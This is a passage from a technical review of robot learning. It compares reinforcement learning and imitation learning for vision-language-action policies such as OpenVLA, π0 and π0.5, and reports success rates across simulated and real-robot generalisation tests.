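Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and tasks. They cite original success rates of about 0.78 for imitation and 0.94 for reinforcement learning in the training conditions, which agrees with the full results but not with the word "comparably". Their own PPO policy came close to the original.

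Their imitation policy did better than the original one, although it learned from only 2,000 demonstrations and trained for an eighth as many steps. It succeeded in 82% of episodes under training conditions and 62% across the fifteen changed ones, compared with 78% and 55% for the original. The difference under training conditions could be chance, but the difference under changed conditions is based on at least 960 episodes and is too large to be explained by chance in the tests alone. The original imitation policy may have trained for too long and fitted the planner's paths too closely. If so, the levelling-off at 16,000 demonstrations may also depend on when training stops.

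Against this stronger baseline, reinforcement learning's lead across the changed conditions shrinks from 21 points to 15. Its visual lead nearly disappears, but its lead in execution is still 36 points.

Poyarkov and colleagues also looked for ways to combine the two methods. One version of PPO adds the ordinary imitation loss on the demonstrations. Another adds a penalty for acting differently from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

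$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probability distributions over the next action differ. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then falls steadily to 0 at step 300,000, after which the policy learns from reward alone.

| Training | Steps in simulator | As in training | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
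|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| PPO, starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| PPO with penalty | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |

The second row is the best evidence so far that trial and error teaches something specific about execution. After a million steps, PPO was already 21 points ahead of imitation on execution. General competence can't explain that lead, because PPO was still 7 points behind in the training conditions and 9 points behind on vision.

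The policy in the third row complicates the explanation, because it also had a million steps of trial and error, but its success on execution was only 5 points higher than that of the imitation policy it started from. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder to change afterwards. It may also explore less, because a policy that gives the demonstrated actions high probability rarely tries others and so rarely visits the states from which it could learn to recover.

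The version with the penalty matched the final PPO policy in half as many simulator steps. But some of these configurations had only one training run, and one result suggests that runs vary a lot. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the penalty gave success rates of 68% in the training conditions and 52% in the changed ones, lower than the 75% and 64% of PPO with no penalty. It is hard to see why a weak penalty would give worse results than either no penalty or a strong one.

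### π0 and π0.5

OpenVLA chooses actions from a fixed list of values, much as a language model chooses words, so the probability of each action is easy to calculate. π0 and π0.5 instead start from random numbers and refine them into a series of movements. PPO needs the probability of the chosen action, which is hard to calculate for this process. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by adding noise during refinement, so that each noisy step has a known probability. In the Flow-Noise version, a network learns how much noise to add. The Flow-SDE version adds noise in a way that should leave the overall distribution of actions the same. Neither version adds noise during testing.

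The experiments used the same pick-and-place setting, with more kinds of receptacle in training. These are the success rates before and after reinforcement learning with Flow-SDE. Here, the vision group includes reworded instructions, and the execution group has no test with a new starting pose for the arm.

| Test conditions | π0 before | π0 after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
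| As in training | 38.4% | 78.8% | 40.1% | 90.9% |
| Vision | 32.6% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Semantics | 8.4% | 25.4% | 16.6% | 34.5% |
| Execution | 13.2% | 31.5% | 22.4% | 45.4% |
| Average of the three groups | 18.1% | 39.3% | 26.4% | 49.3% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled both models' success under changed conditions, but success in the training conditions rose by a similar or larger factor. The relative drop from training to changed conditions therefore hardly changed for π0 (from 53% to 50%) and grew for π0.5 (from 34% to 46%, or to 40% with Flow-Noise), so the policies became no more robust by this measure.

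The pattern across the groups also differs from the OpenVLA result, since the largest gain in points was in vision. But vision improved less relative to the gain in the training conditions. Chen and colleagues think this is because they froze the part of the model that processes images and text and trained only the part that produces actions.

Reinforcement learning didn't always teach the policy to cope with an object that moves mid-episode. Training with Flow-Noise raised success in that test from 13.5% to 54.7% for π0.5 but only from 9.6% to 10.9% for π0, even though π0's success in the training conditions doubled. The researchers suspect that π0 overfits because it receives the arm's joint angles as an input, which π0.5 does not.

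These gains overstate the advantage over imitation, because they are measured from a starting policy trained by a short period of imitation, not from the best policy that imitation could produce. The same paper has a fairer comparison for LIBERO's standard tasks. Reinforcement learning raised a π0.5 policy trained on 40 demonstrations from 77.1% to 98.3%, while imitation of the full set of 1,692 demonstrations reached 96.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore beat full imitation by 1.4 points, though with far fewer demonstrations. Both policies were tested under standard conditions, so the results don't show which is more robust.

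Two further tests suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to new scenes but not clearly to new tasks. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot performs five tasks in a row, π0.5 trained in three scenes and was tested in a fourth with different textures, lighting and layout. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate there from 61.3% to 79.1%. On Meta-World, the policy trained on 45 tasks and then attempted five new ones. Its success rate rose steadily on the 45 tasks but fluctuated on the new ones without a clear gain.

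### Changed versions of LIBERO

*VLA-RFT* (2025) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning on LIBERO tasks with shifted objects, shifted goals, a different gripper starting position, or all three at once. Reinforcement learning improved success under every kind of change, by more than 6% for shifted goals and for the combination. These shifts are specific to this paper, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus.

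The improvements are far smaller than the 39-point lead in execution for OpenVLA, although all of these changes concern positions. The smallest improvement was for the gripper's starting position, whereas a new starting pose produced one of the two largest leads in the OpenVLA experiment. The size of the shifts may explain part of the difference, because a policy that still succeeds after a small shift has little to gain from learning to recover.

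### Combining simulated practice with real demonstrations

Reinforcement learning with a physical robot is slow and can damage the equipment, so most of this work uses simulators. A policy may then forget how real camera images look. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, try to prevent this by training in two stages:

1. The model imitates a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task.
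2. It continues with reinforcement learning in the simulator, while every update also includes an imitation loss on the real demonstrations.

They tested the policies on a real arm that had to put objects in a bowl, push a cube of a given colour, open a drawer and close it. The table shows the average success rates over the four tasks.

| Model | Imitation, real demonstrations only | Imitation, real and simulated demonstrations | Both stages |
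|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

Each figure comes from one trained policy per task, tested in 20 to 64 trials, so some differences on single tasks are uncertain. For π0.5, success at putting objects in the bowl rose from 69% to 81% after reinforcement learning, but the increase could be chance. Successes at opening the drawer rose from 2 to 13 out of 20 trials, and the 95% Wilson intervals (3% to 30% and 43% to 82%) do not overlap.

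On the bowl task, Shi and colleagues also tested π0.5 with new kinds of objects and, in a separate test, with the gripper shifted by 5 centimetres and turned by 30 degrees at the start. The policy trained with reinforcement learning had the highest success rate in both tests, and its success rate fell the least from familiar conditions. These results on a real robot agree with the simulated results for OpenVLA.

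Removing either kind of imitation greatly reduced success. Without real demonstrations in either stage, success on the bowl task fell from 81% to 6%. Training without real data in a simulator with heavily randomised table and background textures reached only 11%. When the first stage left out the simulated demonstrations, the policy still had almost no success in the simulator after three million steps of reinforcement learning. OpenVLA had managed without its initial demonstrations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so how much imitation a policy needs before reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model and the task.

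The second stage saved human effort. On the drawer-opening task, the combined method with 20 real demonstrations did better than imitation with 200, which take about two working days to record. The combined method also required a day to build the simulator, which all four tasks shared, and about 11 hours of computing.

### Would demonstrations of corrections close the gap?

If reinforcement learning generalises better because the policy encounters mistakes during training, including mistakes in the demonstrations might help imitation learning catch up. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described a way to collect such data. The policy acts, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. After a few rounds, the data cover the errors that this policy makes.

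Imitation with corrections would be convenient to test on the simulated table, because a motion planner can calculate a path from almost any position of the arm and the object. If it matched PPO on execution, PPO's advantage over imitation without corrections would come from the states in the training data. If a gap remained, the reward would probably matter too. For example, PPO can discover a grip that works even after a clumsy approach, whereas an imitator is limited to the planner's way of grasping.

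Shi and colleagues ran a related test with π0.5. They recorded simulated attempts by a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, and had the model imitate these together with the real demonstrations. On the bowl task, this gave 75% success, close to the combined method's 81%. On the drawer task, the better recordings raised success only from 10% to 20%, compared with 65% for the combined method, which used about the same amount of simulated experience. Higher-quality demonstrations were therefore not enough for the drawer. But a skilled policy seldom makes a beginner's mistakes, so its recordings probably contain few examples of how to correct them.
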